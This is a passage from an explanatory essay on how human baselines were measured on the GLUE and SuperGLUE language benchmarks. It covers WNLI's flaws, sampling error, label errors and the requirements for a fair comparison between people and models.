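| Average of all nine tasks | 87.1 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

With 1,000 training examples, BERT scored below people on all three tasks where it had beaten them. On QQP, it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to match them. Reducing the training data lowered BERT's score least on QNLI, perhaps because both the task's sentences and part of BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia.

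RTE and MNLI show the same dependence on training data. Both are inference tasks, and people scored about the same on each, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE than on MNLI. RTE has 2,500 training examples, while MNLI has 393,000. BigBird did much better than BERT on RTE, probably because it was trained on MNLI at the same time.

Even 500 examples is 25 times as many as the workers practised on. But the workers could read instructions, while BERT with a new classification head has to learn what the task is from labelled examples alone. The low-data runs show how much BERT's scores depended on the training sets, but they aren't an equal comparison with the workers either.

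### One task decides the lead

People led BigBird by 3.2 points on average. WNLI contributed 30.8/9, or 3.4 points, which is more than the whole lead. The averages with and without it are

$$\text{nine tasks:}\quad \frac{783.45}{9} = 87.1 \ \text{(people)}, \qquad \frac{754.7}{9} = 83.9 \ \text{(BigBird)}$$

$$\text{without WNLI:}\quad \frac{687.55}{8} = 85.9 \ \text{(people)}, \qquad \frac{689.6}{8} = 86.2 \ \text{(BigBird)}$$

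So BigBird was already ahead by about 0.3 points on the other eight tasks, but that lead is too small to mean much. BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set, on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the one the workers saw. If BigBird gained as much from the revision, its lead on the eight tasks shrinks to less than 0.1 points. The human scores also come from samples, and with 500 items, a score of 92% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

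In May 2019, people were still clearly ahead on GLUE if one counted a task with 146 test items, but a model had caught up with them if one left it out.

### What was wrong with WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small". Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, from the trophy to the suitcase. A system that relies on a cue elsewhere in the sentence will choose the same noun both times and get one of the two wrong.

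For GLUE, Wang and colleagues turned the schemas into inference items by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. When the trophy sentence uses "large", it entails "The trophy is too large" but not "The suitcase is too large".

This version was hard to learn from because it had only 634 training examples, and sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the other candidate and the opposite label. A model that memorised the label for each training sentence would get the matching development item wrong. One of Wang and colleagues' networks scored 9.9% on the development set, far below chance. Researchers normally use that set to choose training settings, but here the models that fitted the training data best could score worse on it.

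The test set used new sentences from fiction, so it did not share this flaw. But 65.1% of its labels were "not entailment", compared with half in training, and no system beat the score for always giving that answer. Many teams submitted "not entailment" for every item. The 65.1 for BERT and BigBird comes from doing this, so on this task the table compares human performance with a fixed answer rather than with the models' predictions.

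Several papers excused their scores on WNLI by suggesting that the task was broken. Nangia and Bowman replied that people scored 95.9% on it, one of their highest scores, so the test items have clear answers. They saw the task as exposing a weakness of models that need large training sets. Both sides were partly right, because the test items were sound but the training and development data were poorly suited to teaching the task.

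### A different format and more data

The first model to beat 65.1% avoided WNLI's training data altogether. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, turned the items back into the kind of problem that BERT had practised in pretraining. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to each noun in its place. If *s* is the sentence with the mask, *c*₁ the right noun and *c*₂ a wrong one, the loss is

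$$L = -\log P(c_1 \mid s) + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \log P(c_2 \mid s) - \log P(c_1 \mid s) + \beta\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the right noun. The second is a penalty that disappears once the right noun is about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one, a threshold set by the chosen β of 0.2.

Their training data consisted of about 1,300 easier pronoun problems and 2.4 million items that a program made from Wikipedia by masking a noun the second time it appeared in a passage.

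| Model and format | WNLI accuracy | Items right out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | 65.1% | 95 |
| BERT, masked pronoun, no further training | 65.8% | 96 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the pronoun problems | 71.9% | 105 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia items and then the pronoun problems | 74.7% | 109 |

With so few items, the standard error is more than three points, so the last two rows are hardly different. Other teams soon adopted the method. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes replacing GLUE's version of the data with one that marks the pronoun and the noun, and training the RoBERTa model with a ranking loss from Kocijan and colleagues.

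In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the later progress came from reasoning and how much from the task's format. They used the version of the task in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and kept the pretrained model fixed while changing only the format. In one format, the model judged whether the pronoun refers to a given noun. In the other, it compared the nouns in the sentence and chose the one that best filled the pronoun's place. RoBERTa's validation accuracy was 21.1 points higher with the second format, and BERT's was 10.5 points higher.

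The difference was smaller between the best runs. Combining the top five RoBERTa runs gave 80% on the test set with the first format and 86% with the second. So the second format helped partly by making good runs much more common. RoBERTa also beat BERT when both used the second format, which suggests that better pretraining helped as well.

QNLI had a similar shortcut. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on another training method, mentions that high scores on WNLI and QNLI required "additional tricks". For QNLI, this meant finding the test items that shared a question and ranking their sentences against each other. Choosing which of two sentences answers a question is easier than judging one by itself, and workers given a random sample of items would rarely have seen both.

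### Past the human score

Microsoft announced that its model had reached 87.6 on June 6, 2019, half a point above the human average. It attributed the latest improvement mainly to a new method for WNLI, which raised the score on that task from 65.1 to 89.0. That gain added 2.7 points to the model's average, which would otherwise have been 84.9. By early July, XLNet held the record at 88.4. *SuperGLUE* reports that this was 1.3 points above the human average but the model beat people on only four of the nine tasks.

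The other tasks followed later. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists an average of 89.7 for Google's T5 and 89.9 for a Microsoft model about a thirtieth of its size. The smaller model got 94.5% on WNLI, or 138 of 146 items. The workers had answered 139 of 145 correctly, so the original 31-point gap shrank to 1.4 points, or about two items.

MNLI and RTE were the last two tasks on which models caught up with people, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining for best language representation*. On MNLI, Microsoft's model scored 92.5 and people scored 92.4, which is a tie given that the human score is based on 500 items.

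Few people who worked on the Winograd schemas concluded that models now had common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write that success on the schemas was not a good stand-in for common-sense reasoning. They cite evidence that lax scoring, leftover word cues and knowledge leaked from large training sets account for part of the progress. They defend small test sets because 100 items are plenty to distinguish a system at 50% from people at 95%. A test of 146 items, however, is too small to distinguish 94.5% from 95.9%.

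Researchers still commonly leave WNLI out when they report GLUE results, a practice that *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls standard. The comparable human score for the remaining eight tasks is 85.9, not 87.1.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE also has a set of 1,100 inference examples that does not count towards the average. Wang and colleagues wrote it to cover particular features of language, such as double negation and quantifiers. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and made small edits so that the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa.

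Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did no better than chance on it. Scores use a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, so 0 again means chance performance.

| Who or what answers | Diagnostic score | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2018 paper | 0.28 | 66.5 |
| Best result by July 2019 | 0.42 | 88.4 |
| Microsoft's smaller model | 0.50 | 89.9 |
| T5 | 0.53 | 89.7 |
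| People | 0.80 | 87.1 |

Models had passed the human score on the GLUE average but were about halfway to it on the diagnostic set. Each system's diagnostic results come from its MNLI classifier, with no training on the diagnostic set, so this is an out-of-distribution test like HANS.

In the table, the human score of 0.80 comes from six language researchers, who labelled only 100 examples, and the 87.1 comes from crowdworkers. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because crowdworkers also did well on a two-label version of the researchers' set. For *SuperGLUE*, workers who had practised on RTE labelled it with 88% accuracy and a correlation of 0.77. A better reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues picked the examples by hand to cover particular features of language, so they did not expect the score to reflect general performance.

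### A low estimate or an unequal contest

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and results on CoLA support this. In an earlier study, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3, which is 4.9 points above the crowdworkers. T5 scored 70.8, well above the crowdworkers but just below the students. This suggests that the models of 2019 had passed hurried non-experts but would still have trailed a careful expert.

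The other reading is that the comparison was unequal, because the models had seen far more of each dataset's labels than the workers had. Expertise would not have made up for that on QQP, where the workers struggled because they didn't know what the labels meant. It is fair to prefer the model if the only goal is to reproduce QQP labels, but the result is weak evidence that the model understands questions better than people do.

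Both readings fit the evidence, but on different tasks. The workers seem to have lacked expertise on CoLA, and to have lacked exposure to the labels on QQP and MRPC.

If more practice had brought the workers level with BigBird on the three tasks where it beat them, and had changed nothing else, their average would have been roughly 89.5. XLNet's 88.4 would then have fallen short, while T5 and Microsoft's smaller model would have passed the human score by a few tenths of a point. Microsoft's DeBERTa later reached 90.8, above even this adjusted score. A better human baseline would therefore probably have delayed the point at which models passed people, but not prevented it, and the gap on the diagnostic set would have stayed the same.

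## SuperGLUE: what the claim of superhuman performance rested on

By the time models passed the human score on GLUE, its designers had already built a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Models took about a year and a half to pass the human score on that benchmark too. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.8 for people. The significance of that half-point lead depends on how the human score was obtained.

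### Tasks that BERT did badly

The designers asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. According to *SuperGLUE*, a task had to test understanding of English text, be solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and have public training data and an automatic score that matched human judgement. The designers tried the remaining candidates on BERT and on crowdworkers. They dropped a task if people needed long training to do it, or if BERT did it nearly as well as people.

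The second test ruled out the large majority of the submitted tasks because BERT was already strong on them, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) recall in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Bowman helped design SuperGLUE. On PAWS, the paraphrase test on which some models trained on other data did no better than chance, BERT scored 91.9% after training on PAWS itself, while crowdworkers scored 84%. The designers rejected a task about badly formed search queries because people led BERT by only six points.

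SuperGLUE is a collection of tasks on which BERT trailed people by a wide margin in 2019, not a representative sample of language tasks. Selecting for a wide margin also favours tasks on which the estimate of human performance happened to come out high, so the human average may be slightly too high for this reason.

### One average from five studies

SuperGLUE's designers selected eight tasks. RTE and the Winograd schemas came from GLUE, the latter in a new format called WSC. The designers took human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers to provide them for the other four.

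| Task | What a person or model decides | Training examples | Human score | Where the human score came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 9,427 | 89.0 | New: vote of five on 100 items |
| CB | Whether a speaker or writer is committed to a statement | 250 | 95.8 F1, 98.9 accuracy | New: vote of five on 100 items |
| COPA | The more plausible cause or effect of an event | 400 | 100.0 | New: vote of five on 100 items |
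| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 100.0 | New: vote of five on all 146 items |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question are right | 5,100 | 81.8 F1, 51.9 exact match | Borrowed: vote of four native speakers |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 101,000 | 91.7 F1, 91.3 exact match | Borrowed: crowdworkers |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 93.6 | Borrowed from the GLUE study: vote of five on 500 items |
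| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 80.0 | Borrowed: average of individuals on 300 items |

Exact match on MultiRC is a severe measure, because a question counts only if every one of its answers gets the right verdict. As on GLUE, each task counts equally, and a task with two measures contributes their average:

$$\frac{89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0}{8} = \frac{718.3}{8} = 89.8$$

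SuperGLUE's designers trained their own workers more carefully than the GLUE study had. Workers practised on up to 30 examples and checked each answer against the gold label. Only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real task. For CB, workers practised on examples that earlier annotators had disagreed about, which were harder than the test examples.

BERT's best average score was 71.5, which it reached with extra training on related datasets. It scored 64.3% on WSC, below the 65.1% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The designers expected the gaps between BERT and human performance to be hard to close.

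### January 2021

Forecasters expected models to reach the human baseline a little later than they did. In August 2020, Matthew_Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*. They estimated March 11, 2021, and the question resolved as December 30, 2020.

A week later, two models were above the human baseline on the leaderboard. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2. Microsoft scored 90.3 with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models, and 89.9 with a single DeBERTa model of 1.5 billion weights. The ensemble is arguably the better match for the human baseline, since most of the human scores also come from a vote.

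Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI" but added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can use what they learned from other tasks to solve a new one with few or no demonstrations. The *DeBERTa* (2020) paper contains the same claim and reservation. Microsoft had trained DeBERTa on labelled examples from each dataset, so the model's score was not evidence that it could solve a new task with few or no demonstrations.

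Bowman told VentureBeat that SuperGLUE's tasks had been among the hardest freely available two years earlier, but that there was now no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress "beyond a small remaining margin". His point about the test's usefulness holds whether or not the models had really outperformed people. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford, likewise used SuperGLUE as its example of language models improving faster than the benchmarks meant to measure them.

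### The audit

In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues re-examined the human scores. By then the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. For each task, the table compares the human baseline with the highest score among the top five systems. Where a task has two measures, the table uses only the first.

| Task | People | Best of the top five systems | Systems' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | +3.4 |
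| CB | 95.8 | 98.6 | +2.8 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | +7.8 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | +4.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | +2.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 98.6 | −1.4 |

Systems outscored humans on five of the eight tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues count six wins out of ten because they include two diagnostic sets that don't affect the average. The sixth win is weak evidence of ability, because it is a score of 100 for treating male and female pronouns alike, and a system that gives the same answer every time also gets 100.

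Their main complaint is that people and systems were scored on different sets of questions. On BoolQ, the crowdworkers answered 100 questions, about 3% of the 3,245 that the models answered. A random sample that small makes the human score imprecise, but it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

The way answers are combined does affect the human score. On WiC, the human score of 80.0 is the average of individuals who scored between 79% and 82%, while on most other tasks it comes from a majority vote, which usually scores higher than the individual voters. A majority vote on WiC might well have scored higher too. If it had raised the WiC score by just over four points, DeBERTa's lead in the overall average would have disappeared.

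Workers' pay also varied. ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, RTE workers earned $17 for the main task and $7.60 during training, and the workers hired by SuperGLUE's designers earned $23.75. The MultiRC rate is unknown. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may account for some of the systems' lead on ReCoRD, which is plausible, but nobody tested this by varying the pay on a single task. They also suggest that pay could explain an 18.2% error rate on MultiRC, but they got that figure by subtracting an F1 score of 81.8 from 100, so it is not the share of answers that people got wrong.

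### The sampling error in half a point

The crowdworkers got 89% on 100 BoolQ questions. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} = 0.031$$

or about three percentage points. A 95% range runs from roughly 83% to 95%. If the workers had happened to get four more questions right, the human average over all eight tasks would have risen by half a point, to 90.3, and tied with DeBERTa.

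The other tasks have errors of their own. If they are independent, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{8}\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n_t}}$$

where $p_t$ is the human score on task *t* and $n_t$ the number of items that people labelled. This needs some assumptions. The items must be a random sample, and the averages of two measures have to behave like ordinary accuracies. MultiRC must consist of 166 independent items, the number that Tedeschi and colleagues give. The formula also yields an error of zero for a perfect score, which is too optimistic, so the calculation below uses 99% for COPA and WSC.

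The calculation has two versions, because "the human score" can mean either how people would do on new questions of the same kind or how they would have done on the exact test set that the models took. In the second case, the error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - n_t/N_t}$, where $n_t$ is the number of test items that people labelled and $N_t$ is the total number in the test set.

| Task | Items people labelled | Items in the test set | Standard error, new questions | Standard error, same test set |
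|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MultiRC | 166 | 166 | 3.7 | 0 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average of the eight | | | 0.73 | 0.52 |

DeBERTa's lead of 0.5 is thus about one standard error on the narrower reading and less than one on the broader reading. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance if people and the model were equally good. The single model's lead was only 0.1.

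Both figures are probably too low, because neither accounts for chance differences in which workers took part, and the first also omits the model's sampling error. The zero for MultiRC is doubtful too because, according to *SuperGLUE*, the human score comes from an earlier release that covered only part of the test set.

However, sampling error is a poor explanation for the later results. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists an average of 91.3 for Vega v2 in 2022, which is 1.5 points above the human average, or between two and three standard errors. An argument against a lead that large has to rest on factors that systematically favour models.

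### Two disputed labels

Faulty gold labels could be one of them. Tedeschi and colleagues read through the datasets and published examples that they considered wrong or ambiguous, including these two:

| | BoolQ | CB |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A passage that calls shower gel an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo" | "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" |
| Question or hypothesis | Is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel? | They've ever made a movie |
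| Gold label | Yes | Contradiction |
| Label that Tedeschi and colleagues prefer | No | Neutral |

The BoolQ label is simply wrong, and a careful reader loses a point for getting the question right.

The CB label is easier to defend. CB is about what the speaker believes, and someone who says "I don't think they've ever made a movie" normally believes that there isn't one. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that nothing follows because the speaker doesn't know whether the film exists, but the label doesn't require the speaker to know. This convention might confuse someone told only that the task was about entailment, but the crowdworkers were told to rate how certain the speaker was, and they matched the gold labels 98.9% of the time.

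WiC looks worse. Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 people at a conference to judge six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the gold label on three. The dataset labels "fall" as having the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 people disagreed and seven agreed. Six hand-picked items can't establish the dataset's error rate, but they suggest why people scored only 80% on it.

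Recent results on a related task are consistent with this. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) scored the same predictions against old and corrected word-sense labels, and the corrections alone raised accuracy by up to ten points. When the researchers merged dictionary senses that differ only slightly, the best models reached about 98.7%.

### How a model can gain from an error

A wrong label that nobody could predict lowers the scores of people and models alike. If an annotator had clicked the wrong button on the shower-gel question, for example, a model that read the passage properly would have been marked wrong, and so would the people. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that bad labels and bad questions caused the majority of the models' apparent errors on most of the older benchmarks it checked.

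It's different if the errors follow a pattern. The people who labelled the training data usually made the same mistakes in the test data, and a fine-tuned model can learn to repeat them. Suppose that 5% of a test's labels are wrong in a way that the wording of the item gives away. A reader who is always right scores 95%. Now take a model that is right on 97% of the sound items and has learned to reproduce 80% of the errors:

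$$\text{score} = 0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 96.2\%$$

$$\text{true accuracy} = 0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 93.2\%$$

(The second line assumes two possible labels, so the model is right whenever it does not copy an error.) The leaderboard would put the model 1.2 points ahead of the reader, although it is actually almost seven points behind.

Bowman and Dahl describe a related effect that occurs even when annotators make no mistakes. Most American speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some would say it does, and neither group is being careless. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples from several entailment datasets. A person answering such an item gives their own judgement, while a model trained on thousands of labels can predict the most common one.

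If people split 60 to 40 on a fifth of the items, agree on the rest, and the gold label always matches the majority, one person scores 92% on average. A majority vote of five people does slightly better, at 93.7%, because on each disputed item there is still a 32% chance that the five will choose the minority answer. A model that has learned which answer most people give scores 100% without understanding anything that the people missed.

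How much this contributed to the SuperGLUE results is unknown. The 2026 study of word senses is evidence that the first effect is real. It compared two kinds of system, and one still shared many of the benchmark's errors while the other largely did not. The kind that shared them was presumably the older supervised systems, which had trained on similar labels.

Nearly all of these problems put people at a disadvantage, but that doesn't prove people would win a fair contest. Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but they write that without a properly run comparison, "we cannot even claim the opposite". A better test might still have favoured the models on some of the tasks, possibly including MultiRC, where the systems' lead was largest.

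### Whether eight tasks can measure understanding

Fixing all of these problems would still leave the phrase "milestone toward general AI" open to a more basic objection. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no collection of datasets can measure language understanding in general. Their title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything, in rooms such as "The Carrot Room".

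Raji and colleagues first object to how SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen. They argue that a test of general understanding should base its tasks on an account of the skills that understanding requires. SuperGLUE's tasks instead came from researchers' proposals, minus those with the wrong licence, an awkward format or too high a BERT score. All eight tasks are in English, and four are question answering and two are inference. Raji and colleagues find little that tests how context changes what a speaker means.

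The suite also mixes knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, and someone who has it can apply it to any text. But knowledge of the world has no natural limit, so we can infer little about the rest of it from a sample.

Averaging scores across tasks makes this worse, because a point gained on one task isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on another. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

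SuperGLUE's designers had made a more modest claim, that the benchmark measured progress toward general-purpose language technology. Raji and colleagues mainly criticise how others interpreted it, and they quote Microsoft's announcement as an example of benchmark scores in marketing. They accept that a high average can show that a method works across the tasks included. But the winning entry did not have to be a single model that could do all eight tasks, because the rules allowed teams to fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each one.

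Taken literally, the objection would count against any finite test, including exams for people. In practice, the important question is how well a score predicts performance on material outside the test. Evidence from HANS and from reading comprehension suggests that the scores of fine-tuned models often predict this rather badly, which supports Raji and colleagues' argument better than the museum analogy does.

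They propose to stop looking for a general benchmark, keep benchmarks for specific tasks in a specific setting, and study broader abilities in other ways, such as systematic test suites and error analysis.

### Four conditions for a better benchmark

Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarking was broken, but they want to mend it. They set four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Where SuperGLUE falls short |
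|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clearly higher score is strong evidence of greater ability at the task, on that kind of text | Word patterns in CB often give away the label |
| Reliable labels | Test items have correct, unambiguous labels, or the scoring allows for disagreement | The BoolQ and WiC items above |
| Statistical power | The test is large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters | WSC has 146 test items |
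| Pressure against bias | A model with harmful social biases does not come out ahead of an equally good one without them | It includes a test for gender bias, but most papers left out the result |

Tedeschi and colleagues noticed that in CB, the answer is usually entailment when the text contains the hypothesis word for word, and contradiction when a phrase such as "don't think" comes before the hypothesis.

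The third condition gets harder to satisfy as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in 20, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand test items are enough to detect the first improvement, but Bowman and Dahl say that the second requires about a hundred times as many. The required number grows roughly with $p(1-p)/\delta^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ is the improvement. By that formula the increase is closer to twelvefold, because scores near the ceiling vary less. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour, which they think the field could afford, but not often.

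An easier way to make a test difficult is to keep only items that a current model gets wrong, as ANLI does. Bowman and Dahl advise against using such sets as the main benchmark, because a new model can rank higher by making different errors from the model the writers targeted, without making fewer errors overall. They prefer to improve the items in ordinary test sets, for instance by having experts add cases that the crowdworkers missed.

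The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Bowman and Dahl define a benchmark as a test of one skill on one kind of text, which is roughly the kind of benchmark Raji and colleagues would keep. They disagree about whether good benchmarks of this kind should remain the main way of setting priorities for research on language understanding. Bowman and Dahl think they should, but admit that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task had yet met all four conditions.

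### What became of SuperGLUE

Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that no successor to SuperGLUE was on the way. Competition on the leaderboard ended in 2022, according to CodeSOTA. Attention was moving to models that work from a prompt, which at first did worse on SuperGLUE's tasks than fine-tuned systems. ChatGPT, given no solved examples, scored 86.8 on BoolQ and 64.6 on WiC in 2023 results cited by Tedeschi and colleagues. Both scores were below the human ones.

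Researchers now mention SuperGLUE partly as a warning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues, with GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples, that using a fixed set of items with one expected answer each encourages developers to tune their systems to those items.

Many later benchmarks have gone the same way. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 and found that 29 could hardly separate the best models any more. They call such benchmarks saturated, and leave human scores out of the definition because these are often missing or inconsistently measured. Keeping the test labels private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 did so. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, with scores $s_1$ and $s_5$, to its standard error:

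$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

An index near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. The BoolQ scores of the five systems in the audit range from 90.5 to 92.4, which gives an index of 0.88, a high level of saturation. That result depends heavily on the √*n* in the index. Akhtar and colleagues use it to stop very large test sets from dominating the index, but it treats BoolQ's 3,245 questions as if there were 57. With the full number, the index is below 0.001, and the best of the five systems can still be distinguished from the worst on BoolQ. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks was fairly stable.

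SuperGLUE is still useful for comparing fine-tuning methods, where the human score is irrelevant. *SSMLoRA* (2025), for example, proposes a variant of low-rank adaptation and tests it on GLUE and SuperGLUE. The datasets are free, familiar and quick to run. Small differences in score need care, though, because a single answer on CB's 57-item development set is worth 1.8 points.

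## What a fair human baseline requires

The test conditions on GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly put people at a disadvantage. A comparison can also be unfair to the models, as in a series of experiments on nested sentences.

### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the main verb "are" has to agree with "keys", and the inner clause's verb "holds" has to agree with "man". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) compared people with a neural network on Italian sentences of this kind. The network did worse than chance on the inner verb, while people did better than chance.

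Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb. In short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With three more words after "man", as in the example with "cabinets", they fell below chance when a singular noun stood between two plural ones, usually preferring "hold" to "holds".

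However, the people and the models took the test under different conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Lampinen noted that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave language models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

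A few examples can't teach a model much English grammar, so the models that passed with the prompt probably had most of the ability already. Without the prompt, the test also measured whether a model treats an unexplained string of words as a grammar exercise. GPT-2 may not have had the ability, since a weaker model might fail even with the prompt.

### Ability and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. A student who lacks the ability being tested may also pass by cheating.

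The way researchers ask a question can also hide an ability. To test whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not, they can ask it to choose, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking the model to choose also requires it to answer a question about grammar, which it can fail to do even when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

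One objection is that people and models fail for different reasons. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Katzir, who argues that people can recover from a grammatical slip given more time, but that extra time and resources are "of no use" to language models. That is less true of models that can compute for longer before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more.

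The distinction could also excuse any failure. For example, language models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, but defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a programming tool. To support such a reply, researchers need a test that removes the suspected obstacle and leaves the rest of the task unchanged, as Lampinen's prompt came close to doing.

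### Seven requirements

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, examined 115 human baselines from studies of large general-purpose models. They used research on AI evaluation and measurement theory, the study of how scores relate to the abilities they are meant to measure, to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* sets similar requirements, including identical test items and an adequate sample of people who are new to the task.

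Together with the problems in GLUE and SuperGLUE, this work suggests seven requirements:

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Say which people "human" refers to | Taking one group's score for the limit of what people can do |
| Give people and models the same items | Mistaking an easier sample for greater ability |
| Match instructions, examples, time and tools, or justify the differences | Mistaking better preparation for greater ability |
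| Recruit suitable people and pay for real effort | Counting carelessness as inability |
| Test enough people on enough items | Ranking people and models by luck |
| Report the uncertainty | Treating a tie as a win |
| Release each person's answers | Leaving readers with only one way to combine them |

On HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and linguists 97%, and either score could appear on a leaderboard as "human". The right group to test depends on the claim being made. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to comply with a rule and when to depart from it, recruited people aged 23 or older with work experience. Its human baseline therefore represents people with some experience of such decisions, but not experts.

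Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that a model gets 450 of 500 items right and people get 440. Let *b* be the number of items that only the model gets right, *c* the number that only people get right and *n* the total. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 30 and *c* is 20, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points. It would be 2.0 points if the model and the people had each answered a separate random sample of 500 items. The shared sample gives a smaller standard error because hard items lower both scores, and so affect the difference less.

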